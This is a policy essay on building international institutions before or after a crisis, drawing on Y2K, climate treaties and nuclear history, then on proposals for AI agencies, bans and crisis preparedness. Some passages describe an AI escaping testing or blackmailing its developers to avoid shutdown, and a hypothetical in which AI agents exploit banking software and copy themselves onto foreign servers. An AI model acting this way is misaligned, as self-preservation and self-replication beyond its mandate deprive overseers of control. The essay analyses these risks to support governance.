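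Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Italy had prepared so little that some official bodies advised people not to travel there, yet it had no serious trouble, and neither did unprepared schools and small businesses. He thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. Few managers recommended this, he says, because they would have been blamed for any failure, whereas managers who advised a full repair could credit the programme if nothing went wrong.

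Thomas, who led this work for the consultancy Deloitte, replies by citing faults that engineers found in testing. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10 per cent of them used dates, and 4 per cent of those had a fault. That is only about three controllers, but Kraft would have had to shut down a production line if one failed.

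These positions are more compatible than they sound, because the fault was real and could be serious in critical systems, but people had badly overestimated how common it was. According to the Senate committee, analysts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. By the end of 1999 they had cut this to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the spending justified, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999.

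### When a successful warning looks false

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been false, or acting on it may have prevented the disaster. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may be an example.

Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or false. If it is sound, disaster follows 90 per cent of the time when nobody prepares and 10 per cent when everyone does. If everyone prepares and nothing happens, the chance that the warning was sound falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If nobody prepares and nothing happens, it falls to 9 per cent. The best evidence of whether a warning was sound therefore comes from people who ignored it.

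That is why Italy matters in the argument about computers, but work done elsewhere may have partly protected unprepared countries. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent repairs to customers worldwide. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies fixed their foreign offices and that late starters learned from early ones. Countries also counted faults differently. *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Japan required institutions to report any fault that might be related to the bug, while most other countries may have reported only serious ones.

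This hidden protection could make preparation look less effective than it was. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 prepared organisations had a serious failure, compared with 8 in every 1,000 unprepared ones. If half of the unprepared organisations had received repairs anyway, the failure rate among the rest would be 11 in 1,000, so preparation would have prevented 6 failures per 1,000 rather than 3. For the failure rate without repairs to be 300 in 1,000, about 99 per cent of the unprepared organisations would need to have received repairs without seeking them. Quiggin argues similarly that if the danger required people to check vast numbers of individual devices, as many experts had said, Italy could not have avoided it by borrowing American software.

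The comparison is therefore good evidence against the predictions of collapse, but weaker evidence about banks and air traffic control, because even countries that did little usually worked on their most critical systems.

### Climate change

Quiggin's *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, contrasts the computer fault with climate change. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the fault with almost no peer-reviewed research into how serious it was, but governments have not acted vigorously on climate change despite decades of research.

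Climate scientists have a much better record than Ehrlich. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, projected that temperatures would rise about 1°C by 2025 if emissions continued on their existing path. The actual rise was smaller, roughly 0.8°C, partly because emissions of methane and CFCs grew more slowly than the panel had assumed.

In March 1989, representatives of 24 countries signed a declaration in The Hague proposing a new or strengthened United Nations authority on global warming that could make decisions even without unanimous agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not sign it. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* examines the climate debates of 1987–1992 and argues that appeals like this one failed partly because they challenged the system of sovereign states.

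The treaties that followed left most decisions to states:

| Treaty | What states promised | What happened if they fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Framework convention, 1992** | Rich countries would aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 | No penalty |
| **Kyoto Protocol, 1997** | Industrial countries would cut emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels by 2008–12 | A country had to make up 1.3 times its shortfall in the next period |
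| **Paris Agreement, 2015** | Every country would set its own target and update it every five years | A committee offers help but cannot punish |

Countries could easily escape Kyoto's penalty for missing targets. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw when its emissions were far above its target. China and India had no targets to meet. The negotiators at Paris gave up binding cuts in return for almost universal membership, but the United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026 and announced that month that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention.

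Carbon dioxide emissions are still rising. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, estimated in November 2025 that emissions from fossil fuels would reach a record 38.1 billion tonnes that year, about two-thirds more than in 1990. The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature in 2025 at about 1.44°C above the pre-industrial level.

Projected warming has fallen, however. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme expected warming of about 2.8°C this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if states kept their pledges. At the time of the Paris conference, projections were between 3 and 3.5°C. Policy, cheaper solar power and changes in forecasting methods all contributed to the drop. If warming ends up well below 3°C, people may say that the earlier warnings were exaggerated, even if acting on those warnings helped to limit it.

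We can't settle that argument by comparing countries. A country that ignores the warning shares its atmosphere with those that cut their emissions, so we can't see what would have happened to it without those cuts. Countries can still learn from one another which policies reduce emissions, but this doesn't test whether the forecast was right.

### Diagnosis, remedy and institution

A forecast can go wrong in its account of the danger, in the remedy people draw from it, or in the institution meant to carry out that remedy.

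| Forecast | Diagnosis | Remedy | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Famine** | Nearly right about population, wrong about food | Better crops and voluntary family planning helped; compulsion did great harm | Could pay for programmes but not stop abuses |
| **Resource limits** | Limits are real, but nobody knew when they would bind | States did not try to halt growth | None for resources as a whole |
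| **Computer fault** | Real fault, greatly overestimated | Useful in critical systems, probably excessive elsewhere | Weak, but enough |
| **Climate change** | Largely right | Cutting emissions works, but states have done too little | Collects pledges and cannot enforce them |

Evidence that a danger is real does not necessarily justify a particular response. Suppose a famine would cause a loss of 100 units and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. Voluntary programmes would prevent 80 per cent of that loss and compulsion 90 per cent. Compulsion would save 9 units compared with doing nothing, but only 1 more than voluntary programmes. The case for compulsion rests on that additional unit, while its harm to the people forced into it is certain.

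Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. A company that buys an unnecessary computer wastes some money, but most of the people whom Indian officials forced to be sterilised could not reverse it when the forecast failed. Ehrlich's critics can also draw the wrong lesson from that failure. An essay in The New York Review of Books observes that alarmists start from a real problem and exaggerate it, while complacent people may start from a reasonable belief about the past and miss what has changed.

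Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", in which states would agree to increase their efforts quickly if early warning signs of a catastrophe appeared. This would let them avoid the most expensive measures while a forecast was still doubtful. But the states would have to agree on which signs counted, and a state that disliked the measures could later dispute the evidence.

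## Why build international AI institutions before a crisis?

Rhodes and Kemp's idea of a treaty that tightens when warning signs appear now has a counterpart for AI. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 political leaders asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed body to the IAEA.

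The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima. Supporters of pre-emptive AI governance want an international AI institution in place before any comparable disaster. They argue that the first major failure may be irreversible, that institutions take years to build, that interests become entrenched over time, and that nobody can develop the necessary expertise in the middle of an emergency.

### A disaster that nobody could learn from

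Many safety rules come from trial and error. Large passenger ships carry enough lifeboats because many people died when the *Titanic* sank without enough. Learning this way requires survivors who can still change the rules, and some advocates doubt that there would be any after an AI disaster.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes this argument in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. People decide when to use a nuclear weapon, but a superintelligent system could pursue its own objectives and might be able to overpower a country's security forces. He calls this the ultimate principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want. Engineers can test what their systems do but cannot explain most of what happens inside them. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, has also asked for binding rules before AI becomes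 hard to control. Kumari reports in *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity* that Türk told governments an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

This argument covers only some of the crises that advocates worry about. Chesterman and Hall say that the first AI crisis might be a cyberattack, a financial shock, a rupture in the labour market or a biological incident. Societies have recovered from most of these kinds of event, and governments could still build an institution after suffering the first disaster. The cases that might leave no second chance are a loss of control over superintelligence and perhaps an engineered pandemic.

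Chesterman and Hall also argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. That may be true when a disaster happens, but governments also pay for guardrails that turn out to be unnecessary. If a guardrail costs 1 unit and would reliably prevent damage costing 20, it is worth building only if the chance of the disaster is above 5 per cent.

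### How long does an agency take?

The IAEA's statute came into force 43 months after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. If governments proposed an AI agency in December 2026 and took equally long, its statute would come into force in July 2030. Setting up inspections could take even longer. The IAEA had no standard agreement for inspecting all of a country's civilian nuclear material until the early 1970s. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and its inspections could not begin until it entered into force, 51 months after it was signed in January 1993.

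Training advanced AI could become much cheaper in 43 months. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that costs $1 billion in December 2026 would cost about $16 million in July 2030. Even if costs fell half as fast, tenfold every four years, the same training would cost about $127 million. By the time an agency designed to watch a few giant companies opened, many more organisations might therefore be able to build what only those companies can build today.

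Governments can move faster than this. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recalls that governments swiftly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. They did so within 13 months of the start of the Arab embargo. In 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering.

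But the founders of those two bodies were mostly allies who wanted the same thing, and none had to show military secrets to a rival. The IAEA's founders included both sides in the Cold War. A coalition of willing states could probably create an AI agency in about a year, but an agency that had inspectors and included the United States and China would more likely take as long as the IAEA did, or longer.

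### Before the winners are known

States may also find it easier to agree on fair rules while they don't know who will benefit from breaking them. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a technology race, and the winner would gain 10 units while the loser would lose 14. Each expects to lose 2 units on average, so both would prefer to call off the race. Once one is clearly ahead, it expects to gain 10 and has no reason to stop.

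Limits also become harder to impose as companies build data centres and armed forces reorganise around AI, because any limit will then take away something that somebody already has. Chesterman and Hall think public concern may fade too, and describe it as a resource that supporters need to channel into building institutions before that happens.

This argument may already come too late for the leading states. The United States knows that its companies build most of the top AI models, just as it knew in 1946 that it alone had the atomic bomb. The argument is more persuasive for the many governments that have not yet formed a view.

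The AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that an early agreement would last. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay apparently from 2025, he expects governments to revise their priorities whenever they learn something new about AI, so an agreement may no longer suit any of them by the time they sign it.

### Expertise and records

Inspectors need tests that both sides accept, staff who can run them, and reliable records of what already exists. Chesterman and Hall point out that most states cannot yet meaningfully regulate the most advanced AI. Many will import their rules and tools.

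Records are especially hard to recreate. Suppose factories make 1 million advanced AI chips a year, and states begin tracking them three years late. If inspectors later trace 95 per cent of the 3 million chips already sold, 150,000 will still be missing, perhaps enough for a large secret project.

Trust also takes time to build. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Jeffrey Ding, studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. For the more complex safety technologies, the two sides needed close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

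This seems the best supported of the four arguments, because it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is or on whether great powers will accept binding rules. Leicht, who rejects most early institution-building, also wants governments to understand AI before a crisis. But national institutes can develop much of this expertise without a new agency.

### What advocates would build

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in 2023, all based on existing or proposed bodies.

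| Institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Commission on Frontier AI** | Establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
| **Advanced AI Governance Organization** | Set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Fast-changing risks; persuading states to join |
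| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Give more countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 | The same systems can do harm; poor infrastructure |
| **AI Safety Project** | Give researchers computing power and access to models | The physics laboratory CERN | Companies may refuse access; it may draw researchers away from them |

Only the second could become a strong institution, and Ho and colleagues left open whether it would monitor anyone. The United Nations' scientific panel now does some of the work they proposed for the first.

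Chesterman and Hall's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would combine parts of the first two. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model, and it would start out weak compared with an institution that can inspect and enforce.

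Chesterman and Hall argue that a coalition of states, scientific bodies, civil society groups and companies could start work without waiting for a universal treaty, with the United States and China joining later. They name eight countries that, along with the Gulf states, could build momentum. They see the main conflict as between governments and private companies, whatever side a government takes in world politics.

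Of those eight countries, only Germany and Singapore had leaders among the first 22 signatories of the September call. Britain, France, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea did not. The call goes further than Chesterman and Hall by mentioning verification, but it is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

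Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. These precedents leave open how much power an AI institution should have, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has much stronger powers than the World Health Organization.

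### A ban on superintelligence

Miotti wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The United States would ban it at home and then seek an international agreement. Each member would enforce the ban on its territory, and members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to develop superintelligence.

He thinks this is enforceable because advanced AI depends on a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Most of the leading chip designs come from the American company Nvidia. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

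Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee dealt with a similar problem in 1946 by proposing that only an international authority should run dangerous nuclear plants. Miotti's ban would need another way to tell permitted projects from forbidden ones, probably inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices on the chips.

Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to eventually make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, a limited incident that reveals a greater danger while there is still time to respond. The falling cost of training supports his concern that time is short, but it also means that a successful ban would become harder to enforce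 every year, so states would have to keep strengthening it.

His comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. He notes that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970, and deterrence or luck may explain much of why none has been used.

### When is it worth building early?

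A simple rule can help show what the two sides disagree about. Building an institution early is worthwhile if:

q × u × e × D > cost

Here q is the chance of a crisis, u is the share of crises from which there is no recovery, e is the fraction of the resulting loss the institution would prevent, and D is the size of that loss. Suppose q is 0.1, u is 0.2, e is 0.1 and D is 1,000 units. The benefit is the product of these values, 2 units, so the institution is worth building only if it costs less than that.

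| | q | u | e | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Original example** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| **A crisis is less likely** | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **The institution is less effective** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| **Both** | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Sceptics mostly dispute q and e. Few people deny that human extinction would be an enormous and permanent loss. Some doubt that AI is likely to cause such a crisis, and Anews reports that Norwegian researchers disagree about the risks and the pace of development. Leicht mainly disputes e, because he doesn't expect the states that matter to accept a meaningful agreement. Those who consider nuclear institutions a poor model for AI also dispute e.

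The rule also shows why a ban needs stronger evidence than an agency that collects information does. With the original values of q, u and D, even a perfect institution would bring a benefit of only 20, so those values could not justify a ban that meant giving up benefits worth 50. The ban might be justified if q were 0.5, because a perfect ban would then bring a benefit of 100. Miotti thinks superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable, so he would choose a high value for q.

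An institution might itself cause a catastrophe, for example by becoming a global tyranny, so a very large D does not make every institution worthwhile. The institution in the original example reduces the chance of an unrecoverable loss by 0.2 percentage points. If it also had more than a 0.2 per cent chance of causing an equally large loss, it would do more harm than good, however large D was.

The rule leaves out crises from which people would recover. An early institution might reduce the damage from those too, so the rule understates the institution's value in that respect.

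### Would the first rules be the wrong ones?

Leicht uses the European Union's AI Act to show how early agreements break down. It began as technical legislation about consumer markets. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had worked out the first compromises. The new negotiators had different priorities and little reason to trust those compromises, and the law almost failed. A treaty would involve more governments and take longer, so new negotiators might take over several times.

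Ho and colleagues also warn that standards may not keep up with AI. For instance, a rule based on the amount of computing used to train a model will miss a growing number of dangerous systems as training requires less computing.

Advocates can reply that states should agree early on procedures and leave the details adjustable. The Montreal Protocol works this way. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds all of them. An AI agency could revise its thresholds the same way, while basic duties such as reporting serious incidents would need little revision.

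This is a good answer for a weak agency, but it creates another difficulty for a strong one, because a state that joins must accept limits that others may later impose. A government might accept that for refrigerants but refuse it for a technology it considers vital to its security.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Hatz reports that critics reject nuclear models for AI because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Critics also argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree more about its danger than about that of nuclear weapons, and that it is developing quickly and unpredictably.

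She replies that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike. It gives them a vocabulary for describing strategic problems. It helps people take ambitious proposals seriously, since governments did discuss international ownership of atomic energy. Researchers can also draw warnings from it, and it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

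That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work, which Støre's comparison suggests. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state that gives some away has less of it. But someone can steal a copy of an AI model without removing the original, so an inspector might find nothing missing.

The nuclear record also gives only limited support to the case for early action. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what stability would mean. If they are right, scientific exchanges between the United States and China might help more at first than a draft treaty.

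### Who would gain from the rules?

Companies that already lead may welcome rules that keep others out. If every developer had to pay $10 million for safety tests, the cost would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $50 million. Companies also help shape the proposals. Of the eleven people who wrote the 2023 paper on four institutions, three worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, though that doesn't make their ideas wrong.

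Chesterman and Hall share this concern. They criticise Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for proposing a US-led forum that left out the United Nations, and they want companies to take part without setting the terms. States could also exempt smaller developers from the most expensive tests, or pay for the tests from a common fund.

The same problem arises between countries. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime did. Miotti's plan depends on a supply chain that "Western countries and like-minded democracies" control. That control would help members enforce a ban, but China could see the plan as a way to preserve an American lead, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

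One response is to offer outsiders something in return. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, in which members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol combined similar rewards and penalties. But the benefits of AI are harder to share safely, because a system that helps a country develop medicines might also help it develop weapons.

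### Will Washington and Beijing accept verification?

Leicht argues that verification would impose "politically untenable costs" on both great powers. Outsiders might need access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves) or to the confidential institutions that check them. They might also need to monitor chip imports and, in China's case, smuggling. Even less intrusive rules could delay the release of new models or reveal how much computing power went into them.

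Leicht also thinks the United States has little to gain from an AI treaty, since it can regulate its own companies without one. Other governments have little leverage over the United States, and American officials may see their proposals as attempts to catch up. Leicht says he is no expert on China and does not discuss its internal incentives, so his argument is considerably stronger for the United States than for China.

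Some forms of verification would reveal less than Leicht fears. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's power use without seeing the model weights. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more technically feasible but doubts that suspicious governments would trust it. Stalin's government had the same worry about inspectors in 1946, and technical progress alone would not have removed it.

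Advocates can take some encouragement from Leicht's own example, the 1922 treaty in which Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships. He attributes the agreement to a change in incentives, because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide. Large data centres are hard to hide too, so states might be able to limit their size without entering them. The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan had decided to withdraw.

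The September call suggests that Leicht underestimated how much other governments would come to care about AI. But as he would have predicted, neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. An agency without them could still develop tests and train inspectors, though it could do little to stop a dangerous project in either country.

### Too early or too late?

Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that states can agree only on weak rules when a technology is new, and that by the time they could agree on stronger ones, lock-in prevents much change.

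Early agreement is difficult because states are uncertain about a technology's benefits and dangers, and so judge them differently. A few states also control most of the technology and want to keep its benefits, while the others worry more about its risks. Both obstacles shrink as people learn more and the technology spreads, but lock-in makes change harder in the meantime.

Suppose a safety rule would benefit each of ten states by 5 units but cost them 20 in total, divided in proportion to their shares of the technology. A state that controls 80 per cent would pay 16 to gain 5, so it would refuse. Once all ten have equal shares, each would pay 2 to gain 5, and they could all agree. But if by then each would also have to spend 6 on changing its industries, each would pay 8 to gain 5, and all ten would refuse.

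Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. International bodies have produced mostly non-binding guidance on it. A few industrialised countries and China dominate the research, and the United States has avoided rules that would burden its companies.

Nuclear power is his example of the later stage. Thirty-two countries had working reactors by 2024, and by then states had adopted many binding agreements. He argues that these mostly gave legal force to earlier guidelines without changing their content, even after Chernobyl. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made existing technical provisions binding but had weak rules on reporting and compliance.

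Rabitz's two cases can illustrate the theory but are too few to test it. Rabitz also has to assume that states would have adopted better nuclear rules without lock-in, but they might simply have wanted to keep control of their own reactors. The Montreal Protocol seems to be an exception, since states reached a fairly strong agreement while the science was still uncertain. It helped that production was concentrated, because the United States, a leading producer, wanted controls. Rabitz allows for exceptions, and in a summary for the British International Studies Association says only that governance will "quite often" be too early or too late.

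He briefly describes AI as a technology with deep uncertainty and geographically concentrated research, which would place it in the early stage, when strong rules are hardest to agree on. His theory lowers the likely value of e for an early institution, but it does not support waiting, because it predicts disappointing rules later as well.

If states tend to give legal force to whatever guidelines already exist, the content of early guidelines matters even while they are voluntary. Standards that describe how inspectors would count chips or test models could later become binding, but standards that mention only general principles might leave governments with little worth enforcing.

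Rabitz also suggests that states can sometimes overcome unequal control by trading concessions on unrelated issues. In the ten-state example, the leading state loses 11 from the rule, while the other nine gain a total of about 41. The nine could therefore offer the leading state something worth more than 11 and still be better off. Leicht lists things the United States might want from other countries, including help with manufacturing, export controls and military bases. He doubts that Washington would currently make even minor concessions to get them.

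## Is it enough to prepare now and build after a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues share Leicht's view that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept a binding agreement on advanced AI at present, but they think a crisis could change both governments' minds. They therefore want states and companies to prepare now and build the main institutions after a crisis. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anyone is hurt.

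They give much the same reasons for the deadlock as Leicht does, and add that regulators are much weaker than the companies. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major AI laboratories spend in a week. Better summits will not remove these obstacles, but a crisis might. Doing nothing would suddenly be worse for both governments than cooperating, and in an emergency officials can override people who would normally block a decision.

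Such an opportunity would be short, so officials would have to use whatever plans they already had. The position is attractive because preparing requires no large concession from either rival today. The drafts and tests would also be useful if governments were ready to agree without a crisis.

### How the preparations would work on the day

Under the Chatham House plan, negotiators would write a treaty before a crisis, settling its purpose, main duties and wording, and governments would adopt it afterwards. The rest of the treaty would be modular, so states could use different parts after a biological attack than after a financial collapse. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible.

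Wilkinson and colleagues take the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a model. It extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States led work on a full draft, which existed years before enough governments were willing to agree. This shows that a draft can be written before it has enough political support and adopted later, although no sudden disaster changed those governments' positions.

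States would also agree on red lines, which describe unacceptable risks, and on the conditions that trigger a response. Officials could then check an event against a list instead of arguing about whether it was an emergency. For example, evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon could oblige states to share what they knew. Within each country, a trigger would activate emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems, under court supervision.

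Few such triggers exist yet. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. China has at least begun to classify incidents. Its national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

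Automatic triggers need to be very selective. If AI systems cause 1,000 alarming failures a year and only one is a real emergency, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would activate emergency powers needlessly about ten times a year.

Somebody also has to judge what is happening. Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and have agreements with the leading companies. Wilkinson and colleagues want these institutes to have a formal crisis mandate, so that leaders know whom to call. The institutes would diagnose the problem and send rapid-response teams to allied countries. Some would need more money to do this. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

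The institutes would need technical means to intervene, such as a kill switch, which shuts down or pauses a system, or a circuit breaker, which stops particular outputs, such as an answer that would help someone overcome an obstacle to a biological attack. Both work best on computers that the AI company controls, since neither can recall a stolen copy of the model. Governments might therefore have to act on the hardware. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggested studying whether the US government would need to know where major data centres are and be able to shut one down quickly. But The Future Society, a policy organisation, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are.

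### Calling the rival

A private line between governments, like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, would help prevent a mistaken war. One government could use it to explain that an AI system had acted on its own, before the other treated the incident as an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes this as one possible use of the notification system that the United States and China discussed in September 2026. In November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the talks still aimed to set up a direct channel.

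The line will be little use if the governments have nothing to report. The consultant Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents.

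Some other authorities have set deadlines for reporting incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, a California law gives companies 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. A European code allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If an escaped AI system started with ten servers and doubled that number every 12 hours, it would control 40 servers after 24 hours, 160 after two days and 640 after 72 hours.

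Companies can report sooner than the law requires. Chatham House recommends that they set up emergency channels with governments and agree in advance on who does what. If competition makes them reluctant to share details, they could share anonymous reports. A prompt report achieves little unless someone can act on it, and The Future Society notes that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

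*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, proposes that every country name officials whom others can reach at any hour. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, aid agencies adopted a system in which one agency leads on shelter, another on health, and so on. The essay finds no equivalent for AI, and asks who would declare an international emergency or speak to the public when false messages were everywhere.

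Regular drills would expose such gaps. RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior US national security officials responding to an AI crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.) A drill can reveal, before an attack, that two agencies each expect the other to order a shutdown.

### One crisis, with and without preparation

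Suppose payment systems fail one Monday in 30 countries, including the United States and China. Without orders from anyone, AI agents built on an American company's model have exploited a flaw in widely used banking software and copied themselves onto rented servers abroad.

| | Without preparation | With preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First day** | Banks report a software fault. The company suspects its model but has time left before any legal deadline. Chinese officials suspect an American attack. | The company reports at once and stops the model on its own servers. Washington tells Beijing what it knows. The failure meets an agreed trigger, so emergency powers take effect. |
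| **First month** | Each government publishes its own account of the cause. Copies of the agents keep appearing on servers abroad. Legislators write rival bills from scratch. | Institutes from several countries publish a joint finding. Server companies remove the copies they can find. Diplomats take up the draft treaty. |
| **First year** | Payments work again and public attention has moved on. A few countries pass their own laws, and a summit ends with a declaration. | States adopt duties to report incidents and share safety tests. They are still arguing about inspection and penalties. |

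Preparation makes the most difference on the first day of a crisis, when it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. By the end of the year, it has produced a treaty similar to the nuclear accident conventions of 1986, which states adopted quickly because doing so meant giving up little. A draft can save diplomats months of work, but a great power can still refuse inspectors, so even the better outcome in the table is a weak institution.

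### Would it be the right kind of crisis?

The payments crisis was a favourable case, because it hurt both great powers and experts could find its cause. A real crisis might be too small to change anyone's mind. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. People could get used to them, as they have to data breaches and road accidents. Kitsch Liao, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

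A larger crisis might be too ambiguous. The humanitarian worker's essay points out that an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure at first, and that investigators might learn AI's role only later, if at all. People may disagree even when the facts are clear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that people interpret evidence of AI risk differently, and asks which warning shots would matter to which decision-makers. If engineers stop an escaped system after two days, one official may conclude that AI is dangerous and another that the safeguards worked.

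Joint investigations might settle some of these disputes, as Wilkinson and colleagues hope. But the teams they consider most feasible would come from allied countries. Beijing might not trust a finding by American and British experts that an American system had acted without orders, so Chinese experts would need to take part or have access to the same evidence.

If a crisis mainly harms one great power, its rival may see an advantage in it. A failure that closed only American banks could lead Washington to suspect China and spend more on AI for defence. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that comprehensive rules are most likely after a crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally, but nobody can control how the harm is distributed.

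A crisis could also be too large for anyone to build institutions afterwards. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which people could regain control of an AI system through extreme sacrifices from cases in which they could not regain it at all. Emergency teams may help in the first case. In the second, societies have to act before the crisis begins, by reducing what an AI system could attack. Delay could turn the first case into the second, since Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

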